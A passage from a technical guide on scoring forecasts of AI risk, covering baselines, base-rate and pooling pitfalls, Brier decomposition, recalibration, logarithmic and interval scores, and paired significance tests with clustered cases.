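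The scorer needs to name the baseline rule and also save its forecasts on the day they are made, ideally with a third party, because records can change later. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases then no longer carried the original figures. They also found that searches restricted to a past date return pages containing later information. Anyone who reconstructs a baseline a year later may therefore use information that no one had at the time.

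*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for climate models, has a good reporting format. It gives each entry one headline skill score against a fixed reference, plus comparisons with the historical average and a simple statistical emulator. The scoring rule should also be fixed in advance, because different rules can give conflicting results and someone choosing afterwards could report whichever they preferred. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested AI weather models on forecasts of when the Indian monsoon would arrive. One model's 15-day forecasts beat the baseline on average error, false alarms and misses, but had a negative Brier skill score. The difference may be due to the small sample.

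### Base rates taken from the test period

Many scorers compute the base rate from the same cases they use to test the forecasts. For example, *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, takes its baseline probability from the evaluation data. *IndiaWeatherBench* (2025) avoids this by averaging over its training data and applying the result to a later test year.

A base rate from the test period uses information the assessor did not have. Suppose the rate of some harm rises from 5% of cases before the test to 20% during it. An assessor who partly anticipated this and said 15% every time has a Brier score of 0.1625. The assessor's skill is +0.11 against the old base rate, which scores 0.1825, but −0.02 against the test-period rate, which scores 0.16. No constant forecast can beat the test-period rate, because that rate is perfectly calibrated by construction, as *Assessment and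 added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015) notes.

Using the test-period rate as the baseline is a serious problem in small samples, even when the underlying rate is stable. With n cases, this baseline has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n), where p is the true rate. For ten cases, that is 10% lower, and so better, than the expected score of a forecaster who knew p. With one case, the baseline is always perfect. If the harm never occurs during the test, the baseline is 0% and scores exactly 0, so the skill score is undefined, since it divides by zero. Finley's skill score of −0.90 also used a test-period base rate, but this made almost no difference with 2,803 cases.

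Taking the base rate from the test sample also makes the Brier skill score improper, except in the limit of very large samples, as Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. With few cases, an assessor may be able to gain by stating a probability other than the one they believe. The score remains proper if the base rate comes from separate data.

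The meteorologist Simon Mason raised a different objection to the base rate in 2004, which Jolliffe and Stephenson discuss. The base rate is so hard to beat under the Brier score that informative forecasts can have skill near or below zero, and readers may conclude that they are worthless. Finley's tornado forecasts, for example, have a skill of −0.90 against the base rate and −0.86 against a constant "no tornado", but +0.36 against 100 alarms issued at random.

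Mason proposed a baseline that depends on the forecasts under test, so that unskilled forecasters would not expect to score below zero. Jolliffe and Stephenson object that a positive score would then no longer imply skill. Random alarms at the forecaster's own rate, one baseline of this general type, also become worse and easier to beat as the forecaster issues more false alarms. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring forecasts to beat the best unskilled forecast, which under the Brier score is a constant probability. That is the right standard for anyone who will use an assessor's numbers as stated. Finley's +0.36 is still worth reporting next to it because it suggests that his alarms carried information.

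### False skill from pooling

In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine a planet with two islands where forecasters can do no better than state each island's usual weather. One island is warmer than the other, and the forecasters predict whether the temperature will exceed a fixed threshold. When Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days and scored both islands together, the forecasts appeared skilful. The apparent skill grew as they set the two climates further apart, until the forecasts looked nearly perfect.

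The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose an assessor forecasts whether outside testers will break each model's safeguards within a day. Of 200 models, 100 have strong safeguards and a base rate of 5%, and 100 have weak safeguards and a base rate of 50%. The assessor knows only which group a model belongs to, and forecasts that group's base rate. The pooled base rate is 55 out of 200, or 27.5%.

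| Group | Safeguards broken | Assessor's Brier score | Score of pooled rate | Skill against pooled rate | Skill against group's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 5 of 100 | 0.0475 | 0.0981 | +0.52 | 0 |
| Weak safeguards | 50 of 100 | 0.2500 | 0.3006 | +0.17 | 0 |
| All models | 55 of 200 | 0.1488 | 0.1994 | +0.25 | 0 |

The assessor's apparent gain, a quarter of the error, comes entirely from the difference between the groups' rates. The assessor gives every model within a group the same probability, so it cannot tell which of the weakly protected models will fail. Each group's rate is 22.5 percentage points from the pooled rate, and 0.225² is 0.0506, the difference between 0.1994 and 0.1488.

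The effect can be large. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rainfall forecasts for the United States using the equitable threat score, the ratio Gilbert devised for Finley's tornado forecasts. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they divided the locations into six groups by how often heavy rain fell and averaged the groups' scores.

The remedy is to compare each case with the base rate of its own group. The scorer can then combine the groups in two ways, which can give opposite results. Suppose a second assessor has a skill score of −0.50 on the strongly protected models and +0.20 on the others. Averaging the two gives −0.15. Adding up the Brier scores before computing skill gives +0.09, because errors on rare events are small in absolute terms and barely affect the total. Rare events are often the most important ones in AI risk, so the scorer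 should always show each group separately. Hamill and Juras caution that small groups give unstable results and that one unusual group can distort the average.

Another remedy is to redefine the event so that it is equally common in every group. For example, the question could become whether a model's failure rate will exceed the usual median for models of its type. This removes the false skill, but the new question may not be the one the developer cares about.

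Whether the assessor deserves credit for knowing the groups depends on who else knew them. If the developer publishes which safeguards each model has, anyone can look up the group, so the baseline should include it. If the assessor worked out from subtle evidence which models were weak, a baseline that included the grouping would hide real skill. The scorer should therefore group cases only by information that was freely available on the day the assessment was issued.

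Hamill and Juras also recommend running the base-rate forecasts through the whole procedure before scoring anyone, to check that their skill is zero.

### Comparable cases when the technology changes

A base rate is only as reliable as the cases used to calculate it. In *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, Wilks found that official US seasonal outlooks had been much too cold and too dry, probably because 1995–98 was warmer and wetter than 1961–90, the period that defined "normal". AI changes much faster than the climate, so even two-year-old cases may mislead, but the past few months usually provide too few cases for a stable rate.

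Suppose some failure occurred in 2 of 40 models released two years ago (5%), 4 of 20 released last year (20%) and 2 of 5 released this year (40%). Pooling all 65 models gives 12%, which is probably too low. Using only this year's models gives 40%, but if the true rate were still 20%, two or more failures among five models would occur by chance 26% of the time.

One compromise is to halve the weight of a case for each year of age. The 40 oldest models count as 10, last year's 20 count as 10, and this year's 5 count in full. The weighted failures are 0.5 + 2 + 2 = 4.5 out of 25, or 18%. The scorer can choose the decay rate that would have given the best forecasts in the past, and should then fix it for the test. If the failure rate really is climbing, any weighted average will lag behind it, so the scorer should also report a trend baseline.

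Another approach is to widen the class and use the broader cases to supplement the few recent ones. If 10% of a wider group of models fail, and the scorer gives that rate the weight of ten cases, the estimate from this year's five models, two of which failed, becomes (2 + 10 × 0.10) ÷ (5 + 10), or 20%. The weight of ten is a judgement about how similar the wider group is to this year's models, so the scorer should record it before the test begins.

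Old cases are sometimes more useful for forecasting changes than levels. The failure rates of 2024 models may be a poor guide to those of current models, but the typical change in failure rate from one model to its successor may still be informative.

Comparable cases should also have passed through the same selection as the cases being forecast. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) advises checking that the baseline is calibrated in actual use, which it may not be if it ignores information used to decide whether to issue a forecast. Suppose an assessor issues forecasts only for models that trigger an internal alert. If 20% of those models cause trouble, compared with 5% of all models, the fair base rate is 20%.

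None of these baselines is neutral, because each depends on a theory. Applying persistence to AI capability amounts to predicting that progress will stop, which is a bold claim. A trend baseline assumes that whatever drove recent growth will continue, and a base rate assumes that the next model belongs with the earlier ones. Jolliffe and Stephenson similarly conclude from the mathematics that there is no unique absolute benchmark for skill. A skill score therefore compares the assessor's assumptions with the baseline's, and the scorer should state what each baseline assumes.

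Reporting both a no-change baseline and a trend baseline helps, but may not be enough. Suppose models score 40% on each of two benchmarks and have been gaining 10 points per release. An assessor forecasts 48% on both for the next release, and the results are 51% and 41%. The mean squared error is 61 for the no-change baseline, 41 for the trend baseline and 29 for the assessor. The assessor beats both baselines, but a rule of always averaging the two would have forecast 45% on each benchmark, for a slightly lower error of 26.

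## Computing skill, reliability and resolution

Once the scorer has fixed a baseline, computing the skill score takes one division. The score shows whether an assessor beat the baseline, but not why. An assessor with a negative score may know nothing, or may know a good deal and state it with too much confidence, as Finley did. The scorer should ignore the forecasts in the first case and correct them in the second, and can tell the two cases apart using Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score.

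### Murphy's three terms

The scorer starts by grouping the cases by stated probability. For each group, let w be its share of all cases, p the stated probability, and f the observed frequency, which is the share of the group's cases in which the event happened. Let b be the base rate across all the cases. Then:

**Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty**

- reliability = the sum over groups of w(p − f)²
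- resolution = the sum over groups of w(f − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so lower values are better, despite the name. It is zero if events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time, events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time, and so on.

*Resolution* measures how far the groups' frequencies lie from the base rate, and higher values are better. An assessor who gives every case the same probability has a resolution of zero. The maximum equals the uncertainty, and an assessor reaches it only if the event happens in either every case or no case within each group.

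*Uncertainty* depends only on the outcomes. It is the Brier score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate, so it is 0.25 when the event happens half the time and close to zero when it is very rare.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the short proof. Within one group, the average squared error is (p − f)² + f(1 − f), by the same algebra that shows the Brier score is proper. The average of (p − f)² over the groups is the reliability term. The other term, f(1 − f), is the error that would remain if the assessor had stated the observed frequency. Its average over the groups is b(1 − b) minus the resolution, because the total variance of the outcomes is the variance within groups plus the variance between them.

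If the baseline is the base rate of the same cases, its Brier score is the uncertainty term. The skill score is then 1 − (reliability − resolution + uncertainty) ÷ uncertainty, which simplifies to:

**skill = (resolution − reliability) ÷ uncertainty**

An assessor therefore beats the sample base rate only if the resolution term is larger than the reliability term.

### An assessor who loses to the base rate

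Suppose an assessor forecasts whether each of 200 AI models will have a certain kind of safety failure within a month of release, using only the probabilities 5%, 30% and 80%.

| Stated probability | Cases | Events | Observed frequency | Contribution to reliability | Contribution to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 6 | 5% | 0 | 0.0049 |
| 30% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.0025 | 0.0009 |
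| 80% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0.0240 | 0.0101 |
| All | 200 | 28 | 14% | 0.0265 | 0.0159 |

The uncertainty is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204, so the Brier score is 0.0265 − 0.0159 + 0.1204 = 0.1310. The skill score is (0.0159 − 0.0265) ÷ 0.1204, or −0.09, which means that forecasting 14% every time would have done better.

But the forecasts contain information. Models the assessor gave an 80% chance of failure failed eight times as often as those given 5%. A developer who could do extra testing on only 30 models would have caught 12 of the 28 failures by choosing those at 80%, compared with about four by choosing at random.

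The assessor scores worse than the baseline almost entirely because of the reliability term, and about nine-tenths of that term comes from the 80% forecasts. If the scorer replaces the three forecast probabilities with the observed frequencies of 5%, 20% and 40%, the reliability term falls to zero. The Brier score becomes 0.1204 − 0.0159 = 0.1045 and the skill score rises to +0.13, which shows that an assessor can score worse than the baseline and still have useful information.

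Even a good forecasting system can score worse than the base rate. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, examined daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. One set came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose system they describe as world-leading. That system's Brier score was 0.266, against 0.244 for the base rate, which gives a skill score of −0.09. Its reliability term was 0.066 and its resolution 0.044. A reference forecast based on past climate had a better Brier score, 0.234, but a resolution of only 0.032. The European system therefore distinguished wet days from dry ones better than the reference forecast did, but its probabilities were less accurate when taken at face value.

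The decomposition also guards against comparing Brier scores from different sets of cases. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave AI models the text of 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no access to news. They report these terms for Claude Opus, an Anthropic model:

| Questions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
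|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 | +0.11 |
| Settled from mid-2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 | +0.10 |

The model's Brier score was better on the newer questions, even though it may have seen the answers to the older ones during training. The newer questions' lower uncertainty more than accounts for the improvement. Resolution was lower on the newer questions, as expected if the model could no longer rely on memory, but better calibration made up for most of that loss.

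The differences can be much larger. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) simulated medical forecasts for several groups of patients. A forecaster who overstated the risks by 10 percentage points scored 0.064 in one group, while a forecaster who knew every patient's exact risk scored 0.168 in another group, whose outcomes were harder to predict.

### What recalibration can fix

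*Recalibration* replaces stated probabilities with frequencies estimated from past cases. Zhu and Ebert explain in a guide for weather forecasters that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. If an assessor gives two models the same 30% probability, correcting that number cannot show which model is more dangerous.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an extreme example. Half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and the other half have a 10% chance, but the forecaster says 50% every time. The event happens half the time, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and recalibration would change nothing. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25, whereas a forecaster who could tell the two groups apart would have an expected score of 0.09.

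Recalibrating and scoring on the same data makes the result look too good, because the corrected probabilities also fit chance variation in that sample. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, shows that the usual decomposition overestimates what recalibration could achieve. On average, fitting one frequency, f, per group lowers the Brier score on the fitted cases by roughly the sum of f(1 − f) over the groups, divided by the number of cases, and raises the score on new cases by the same amount. For the 200 models, that amount is (0.0475 + 0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 200, or about 0.0022. The restated forecasts should therefore score about 0.109 on new cases of the same kind, rather than 0.1045.

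The problem is worse with fewer cases per group. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert recalibrated 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the last. In the highest of five groups, the event happened all 8 times, so the corrected forecast became 100%, but eight summers are too few to justify that certainty. Siegert also fitted a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers. The Brier score fell from 0.139 to 0.128 with the curve and to 0.116 with the five groups, though the larger improvement is more likely to be partly due to chance.

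The scorer should learn the correction from earlier cases and test it on later ones. If there are too few cases for that, the scorer can split them into, say, five parts and correct each part using the other four. Either way, the correction works only while the assessor's habits stay the same. An assessor who learns that events they rated 80% likely happened 40% of the time may start saying 40%, and the old correction would then push those forecasts too low.

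Pursuing calibration alone can also eliminate resolution. AI researchers often report *expected calibration error*, which averages the gaps between stated and observed frequencies without squaring them. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes it as the absolute-value counterpart of the reliability term. For the 200 models it is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.085, but an assessor who said 14% every time would get a perfect score of zero.

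Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, gives a real example from image classification. Earlier researchers had recommended a recalibration method largely because it gave a low calibration error. On a standard set of images in ten classes, Resin found that this method cut the reliability term from 0.063 to 0.009 hundredths, but more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of misclassified images from 4.9% to 11.0%. A smoother method cut the reliability term only to 0.047 hundredths, but slightly improved the Brier score and left accuracy almost unchanged.

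### The same forecasts against a stronger baseline

The 14% base rate may not be the fairest baseline for the 200 models. Suppose a simple rule based on each model's published safeguards had the best record on earlier releases and scores 0.110 on these cases. The original forecasts have a skill score of 1 − 0.1310 ÷ 0.110 = −0.19 against this rule, and the restated ones have +0.05.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Skill against base rate (0.1204) | Skill against simple rule (0.110) |
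|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.1310 | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| Restated at observed frequencies | 0.1045 | +0.13 | +0.05 |

The +0.05 lead is sensitive to small changes in score. If the restated forecasts scored 0.109 on new cases and the rule still scored 0.110, the lead would shrink to about +0.01.

Siegert shows how to adapt the decomposition to any baseline. Reliability is the assessor's score minus the recalibrated score, resolution is the baseline's score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the baseline's score. With the simple rule as the baseline, reliability is still 0.0265, but resolution falls from 0.0159 to 0.0055. About two-thirds of the assessor's apparent ability to separate safe models from unsafe ones disappears when the baseline can also separate them.

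*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) decomposes the baseline's score too, for AI systems that compete against prediction-market prices. The uncertainty term is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels. The assessor's gain is the assessor's resolution minus the baseline's, plus the baseline's reliability term minus the assessor's. If the simple rule has a resolution of 0.0114 and a reliability term of 0.0010, the assessor gains 0.0045 from better sorting and loses 0.0255 from worse calibration, for a net loss of 0.0210.

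An assessor with less resolution than the baseline may still be worth keeping, because the two may draw on different information. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI weather model with the Met Office's physics-based model on British temperatures. The AI model was less accurate for the first four days ahead. But a blend that gave 80% of the weight to whichever model was more accurate at a given lead time, and 20% to the other, beat both models at every lead time tested. Before rejecting an assessor for losing to a baseline, a scorer should check whether a blend of the two beats the baseline alone.

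### Reading a reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* plots observed frequency against stated probability. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Points fall below it when the event happened less often than the assessor stated, and above it when the event happened more often. The points for the 200 models are at (5%, 5%), (30%, 20%) and (80%, 40%), so the assessor was calibrated at 5% but overstated the two higher risks, by 10 and 40 percentage points.

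A horizontal line added at the base rate shows where every point would lie if the forecasts had no resolution. A group improves the skill score against the sample base rate only if its point is vertically closer to the diagonal than to this line. The 5% forecasts pass this test. The 30% forecasts fail because the observed 20% is 10 points from the stated probability but only 6 from the base rate. The 80% forecasts also fail, because the observed frequency is 40 points from the stated probability and 26 from the base rate. This assessor would have scored better by abstaining in both of the failing groups and using the base rate instead.

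The diagram should also show how many cases each point represents and how much each point could vary by chance, because an average of 30 cases is much less stable than an average of 120.

### How the choice of bins changes the result

Most assessors use more than three probabilities. If they state 31%, 32% and 34%, the scorer has to group similar forecasts into bins to get a meaningful frequency, and the choice of bins affects the results. Merging the 30% and 80% forecasts for the 200 models gives one bin of 80 cases, with an average forecast of 48.75% and an observed frequency of 27.5%.

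| Bins | Reliability | Resolution | Sum of the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 30% and 80% separately | 0.0265 | 0.0159 | 0.1310 |
| 5% separately, 30% and 80% merged | 0.0181 | 0.0122 | 0.1263 |

The assessor now appears better calibrated, although no forecast has changed. The terms also no longer add up to the true Brier score of 0.1310, because the formula treats all 80 forecasts as if they had been 48.75%. Bins that are too narrow, by contrast, inflate resolution. If every forecast has its own bin, each observed frequency is 0% or 100%, so resolution reaches its maximum even if the forecasts are random numbers.

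Even a small change in the number of bins can matter. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram for one set of rain forecasts from Niamey with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the results differed drastically. An assessor who is free to choose the number of bins can pick the one that makes the forecasts look best.

Their solution is a method called CORP, which lets the data determine the bins under one assumption: a higher stated probability should never correspond to a lower chance of the event. The procedure, known as the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, has three steps:

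1. Sort the cases by stated probability and compute the observed frequency at each distinct value.
2. Wherever a higher forecast has a lower observed frequency than the forecast before it, merge the two and compute their joint frequency.
3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise.

For example, suppose an assessor makes ten forecasts each at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the event happens 1, 3, 2 and 5 times. The observed frequencies are 10%, 30%, 20% and 50%. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them into one bin with 5 events in 20 cases. The recalibrated forecasts are 10%, 25%, 25% and 50%.

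CORP then computes reliability and resolution as differences between Brier scores, as Siegert does. The terms always add up exactly, neither can be negative, and two scorers with the same data get the same answer. For the 200 models, the frequencies already rise with the forecasts, so CORP merges nothing and gives the same terms as Murphy's formulas.

Murphy's decomposition and CORP give opposite results for a forecaster who gets everything backwards. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that Murphy's resolution ignores direction, so someone who says 0% before every event and 100% before every non-event gets the highest possible resolution. Anyone who knew to reverse those forecasts would have perfect information. CORP merges all the cases into one bin and gives a resolution of zero. This is usually more sensible, since a scorer rarely has good reason to expect an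 assessor to keep being wrong in the same way.

CORP still has the optimistic bias that comes from recalibrating and testing on the same cases. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, it estimated the true frequencies more accurately than fixed bins in almost every setting. A very small number of fixed bins did slightly better when the true frequencies hardly changed with the forecasts. This is the situation of an assessor with almost no resolution, so a small positive value from CORP is weak evidence of skill.

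### The logarithmic score

The Brier score is not very sensitive to differences between small probabilities, which are common in AI risk. The *logarithmic score* is another proper scoring rule. It is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, where p is the stated probability and ln is the natural logarithm. A lower score is again better.

| Stated probability of an event that then happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
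|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

If the assessor of the 200 models had said 0% instead of 5% for the 120 safest ones, the Brier score would have risen only from 0.1310 to 0.1325, even though six of those models failed. The logarithmic score would have been infinite. For someone relying on the assessor to rule out a serious harm, the logarithmic score reflects the mistake better.

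The two rules can also give different results for ordinary forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, the assessor's original forecasts average 0.409, the base rate 0.405 and the restated forecasts 0.345. The skill scores are −0.01 for the original forecasts and +0.15 for the restated ones, compared with −0.09 and +0.13 under the Brier score. The original forecasts score almost as well as the base rate because the logarithmic score gives more weight to the assessor's accurate 5% forecasts. The same decomposition gives a reliability of 0.409 − 0.345 = 0.064 and a resolution of 0.405 − 0.345 = 0.060.

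An infinite score is awkward because one such mistake outweighs any number of good forecasts. Capping the penalty avoids this, but *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a way to train AI forecasters, shows that a capped logarithmic score is no longer proper. Suppose the scorer treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when the event happens. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.05% then does better by stating 0%, because the penalty is the same if the event happens and slightly smaller if it doesn't. A safer fix is to refuse forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% and set the most extreme permitted values in advance.

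The logarithmic score is also vulnerable to errors in the data. If someone wrongly records a harm to which the assessor gave a probability of 0.01%, that case adds 9.2 to the total, more than 20 times the average score in the example. A single case can add at most 1 to the total Brier score. For rare and serious harms, it makes sense to report both scores, name one in advance as the main result, and check by hand any case that accounts for most of the logarithmic score.

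The choice of score also affects training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared AI models trained to forecast under different proper scores. Their overall Brier scores improved by similar amounts, but through different combinations of less bias, better information and less random variation.

### What ranking measures leave out

Many evaluations of AI classifiers report the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the success rate on Mason and Weigel's test, in which the task is to tell which of two cases had the event when only one did. Ties count as half a success. The 200 models form 28 × 172 = 4,816 such pairs, and the AUC is about 0.76.

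The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Changing forecasts of 5%, 30% and 80% to 5%, 20% and 40% leaves it unchanged, as does any correction that preserves the order, apart from the effect of new ties. Changing them to 90%, 95% and 99% would also leave the AUC at 0.76, but the Brier score would rise to 0.73. A developer choosing which models to test first needs only the order, but someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know whether events forecast at 5% happen about 5% of the time, which the AUC doesn't measure.

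### Scoring counts and intervals

Some assessors forecast a quantity, such as the number of incidents next quarter. The scorer could ask only whether the count will exceed 20, but that treats 21 and 200 alike. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, covers every threshold at once:

**CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])² dt**

Here F(t) is the stated probability that the count will be at most t, y is the count that occurred, and 1[t ≥ y] is 1 if t is at least y and 0 otherwise. Each threshold t contributes the Brier score for the forecast "the count will be at most t". (For ordered levels such as low, medium and high, the ranked probability score does the same job.)

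Suppose an assessor gives equal chances to 10, 20 and 30 incidents, and 22 occur. Between 10 and 20, F is one third and should have been 0, which adds 10 × (1/3)² = 1.11. Between 20 and 22, F is two thirds and should have been 0, which adds 2 × (2/3)² = 0.89. Between 22 and 30, F is two thirds and should have been 1, which adds 8 × (1/3)² = 0.89. The CRPS is the sum, 2.89 incidents.

For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error. If last quarter's count was 20, the persistence baseline scores 2 and beats the assessor. If 35 incidents had occurred instead, the baseline would have scored 15 and the assessor 10.56. Over two quarters, one with each outcome, the assessor's skill score is 1 − 13.44 ÷ 17, or +0.21. Part of that advantage may come from comparing a spread of possible counts with a single number. A fairer persistence baseline would have its own spread, based on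 how much the count has usually changed from one quarter to the next.

Siegert used a baseline of this kind for forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe. The forecasts had a CRPS of 0.138 degrees. Their skill was about +0.36 against the long-run average but only +0.23 against a persistence baseline, because summers had been getting warmer and the previous summer's temperature was a better predictor than the long-run average.

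Many assessors give only a median and a 90% interval, which does not determine the whole of F. The scorer can then use the *quantile loss*. If the assessor states that the count has a probability τ of falling below q, the loss is τ(y − q) when the count y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it is below. Doubling the average loss over many evenly spaced quantiles gives the CRPS, and with only three quantiles it is a rough substitute. Two assessors who both state a median of 20 but give different 90% intervals would score as follows:

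| 90% interval | Score if 22 incidents occur | Score if 60 occur |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 | 1.7 | 27.7 |
| 0 to 100 | 4.0 | 16.7 |

A score that checks only whether the count fell inside the interval would favour an assessor who says "0 to 100" every time. The quantile loss penalises width as well as misses, so the wide interval scores better only if large surprises are common enough to offset the penalty for its width.

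Both scores are in the units of the forecast. If a scorer averages the scores for forecasts of 50,000 software flaws and forecasts of 20 incidents, the scores for the flaws will determine the result. Computing a separate skill score for each quantity avoids this. Scoring the logarithm of the count also works, but it can change which assessor scores better, so the scorer should choose the scale before seeing the outcomes.

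## Telling skill from luck when harms are rare

A few lucky outcomes can make an unskilled assessor look skilled. The restated forecasts for the 200 AI models had a skill score of +0.13 against the base rate. Of the 30 models with the highest forecasts, 12 failed. If only 8 had failed, the score would have been about two-thirds lower. A scorer therefore needs to know how much chance alone could have changed the score.

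### Comparing forecasts case by case

The most sensitive test compares both forecasts on the same cases. For each case, the scorer subtracts the assessor's squared error from the baseline's, so a positive difference means the assessor did better. The restated forecasts of 5%, 20% and 40%, set against a constant 14%, give these differences:

| Forecast | Outcome | Cases | Baseline's error | Assessor's error | Difference |
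|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No failure | 114 | 0.0196 | 0.0025 | +0.0171 |
| 5% | Failure | 6 | 0.7396 | 0.9025 | −0.1629 |
| 20% | No failure | 40 | 0.0196 | 0.0400 | −0.0204 |
| 20% | Failure | 10 | 0.7396 | 0.6400 | +0.0996 |
| 40% | No failure | 18 | 0.0196 | 0.1600 | −0.1404 |
| 40% | Failure | 12 | 0.7396 | 0.3600 | +0.3796 |

The mean difference is 0.0159 and the standard deviation is 0.1085. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of 0.0077. The 95% interval, which is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 0.001 to 0.031 (+0.01 to +0.26 as a skill score), so it only just excludes zero.

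Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same pairing for comparing two AI models on one set of test questions. Pairing removes much of the luck because a failure gives both forecasters a large error, and the shared part cancels in the difference between their scores. If the scorer had treated the two Brier scores as coming from separate sets of cases, the standard error would have been 0.023, three times as large, and the gain would have looked like noise.

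A *bootstrap* gives an interval without the formula. The scorer draws 200 differences at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and records their mean. The scorer repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the means form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average, but it helps with a skill score, because the baseline's score in the denominator also varies by chance.

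The same quantities show how many cases a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.0159 in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number is

**n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1085 ÷ 0.0159)² ≈ 365**

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With only 200 cases the chance is about 55%, so an assessor with exactly this much skill would fail the test almost half the time.

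Even this overstates how well the restated forecasts would do on new cases, because their frequencies come from the same cases used to score them. Correcting both forecasters for that advantage lowers the expected gain on new cases to about 0.0126. An interval of the same width around that figure includes zero, and detecting a gain of that size would take about 580 cases.

It takes many settled questions to show a small advantage over a strong baseline. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an AI forecaster whose probabilities typically differ from the market price by 15 percentage points needs about 350 settled questions to show a gain of 0.02, and nearly 1,400 to show a gain of 0.01. They use a one-sided test, which needs somewhat fewer questions than a two-sided test. In their simulation, three skilled forecasters led the market by 0.003 to 0.005 after 350 questions, but none of these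 leads was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The difference between the baseline's and the assessor's Brier scores on a single forecast has variance 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², where q is the true chance of the event, b is the baseline's forecast and p is the assessor's. If the assessor copies the baseline, the difference and its variance are both zero, so such cases make a record longer without adding evidence of skill.

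### Counting clusters instead of cases

These formulas assume that cases are independent, but in AI risk they seldom are. An assessor may forecast five categories of failure for one model, and weak safeguards could cause all five. One event, such as the release of a new attack tool, could settle dozens of questions at once. The scorer should put cases in the same cluster if a single surprise could affect all their outcomes, and report the number of clusters next to the number of cases.

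Suppose the 200 cases came from 40 models, with five categories each, and the differences for any one model had a correlation of 0.5. With clusters of m cases and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as with independent cases, or 3 times as large here. The standard error rises to 0.0133, and the interval runs from −0.010 to +0.042. The 200 cases give about as much precision as 67 independent ones, and the test that needed 365 cases would need about 1,100, from some 220 models.

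The scorer can estimate the standard error without knowing the correlation within clusters. In Miller's version of the calculation, the scorer subtracts the overall mean from each difference, adds up the results within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of cases. Alternatively, the scorer can use a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Neither method is reliable with only five or six clusters.

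When Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error more than tripled after clustering by passage. Underestimated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

Overlapping time windows also create dependence. If an assessor forecasts each month whether an incident will occur in the next three months, consecutive forecasts share two months. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard remedy, the Diebold–Mariano test from economics. It is the same paired comparison, but the variance includes twice the covariance between differences one month apart and twice that between differences two months apart.

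A forecaster can also exploit questions whose answers depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone in 2024 forecasting many questions that hinge on the US presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners, while a gambler could answer every question as if one candidate were certain to win, which gives a roughly even chance of an excellent score. When many forecasters compete, the top scorer is therefore likely to be an overconfident one who guessed right. Someone forecasting AI could make the same bet on whether one company's next model will be a breakthrough. Paleka and colleagues suggest scoring forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the record.

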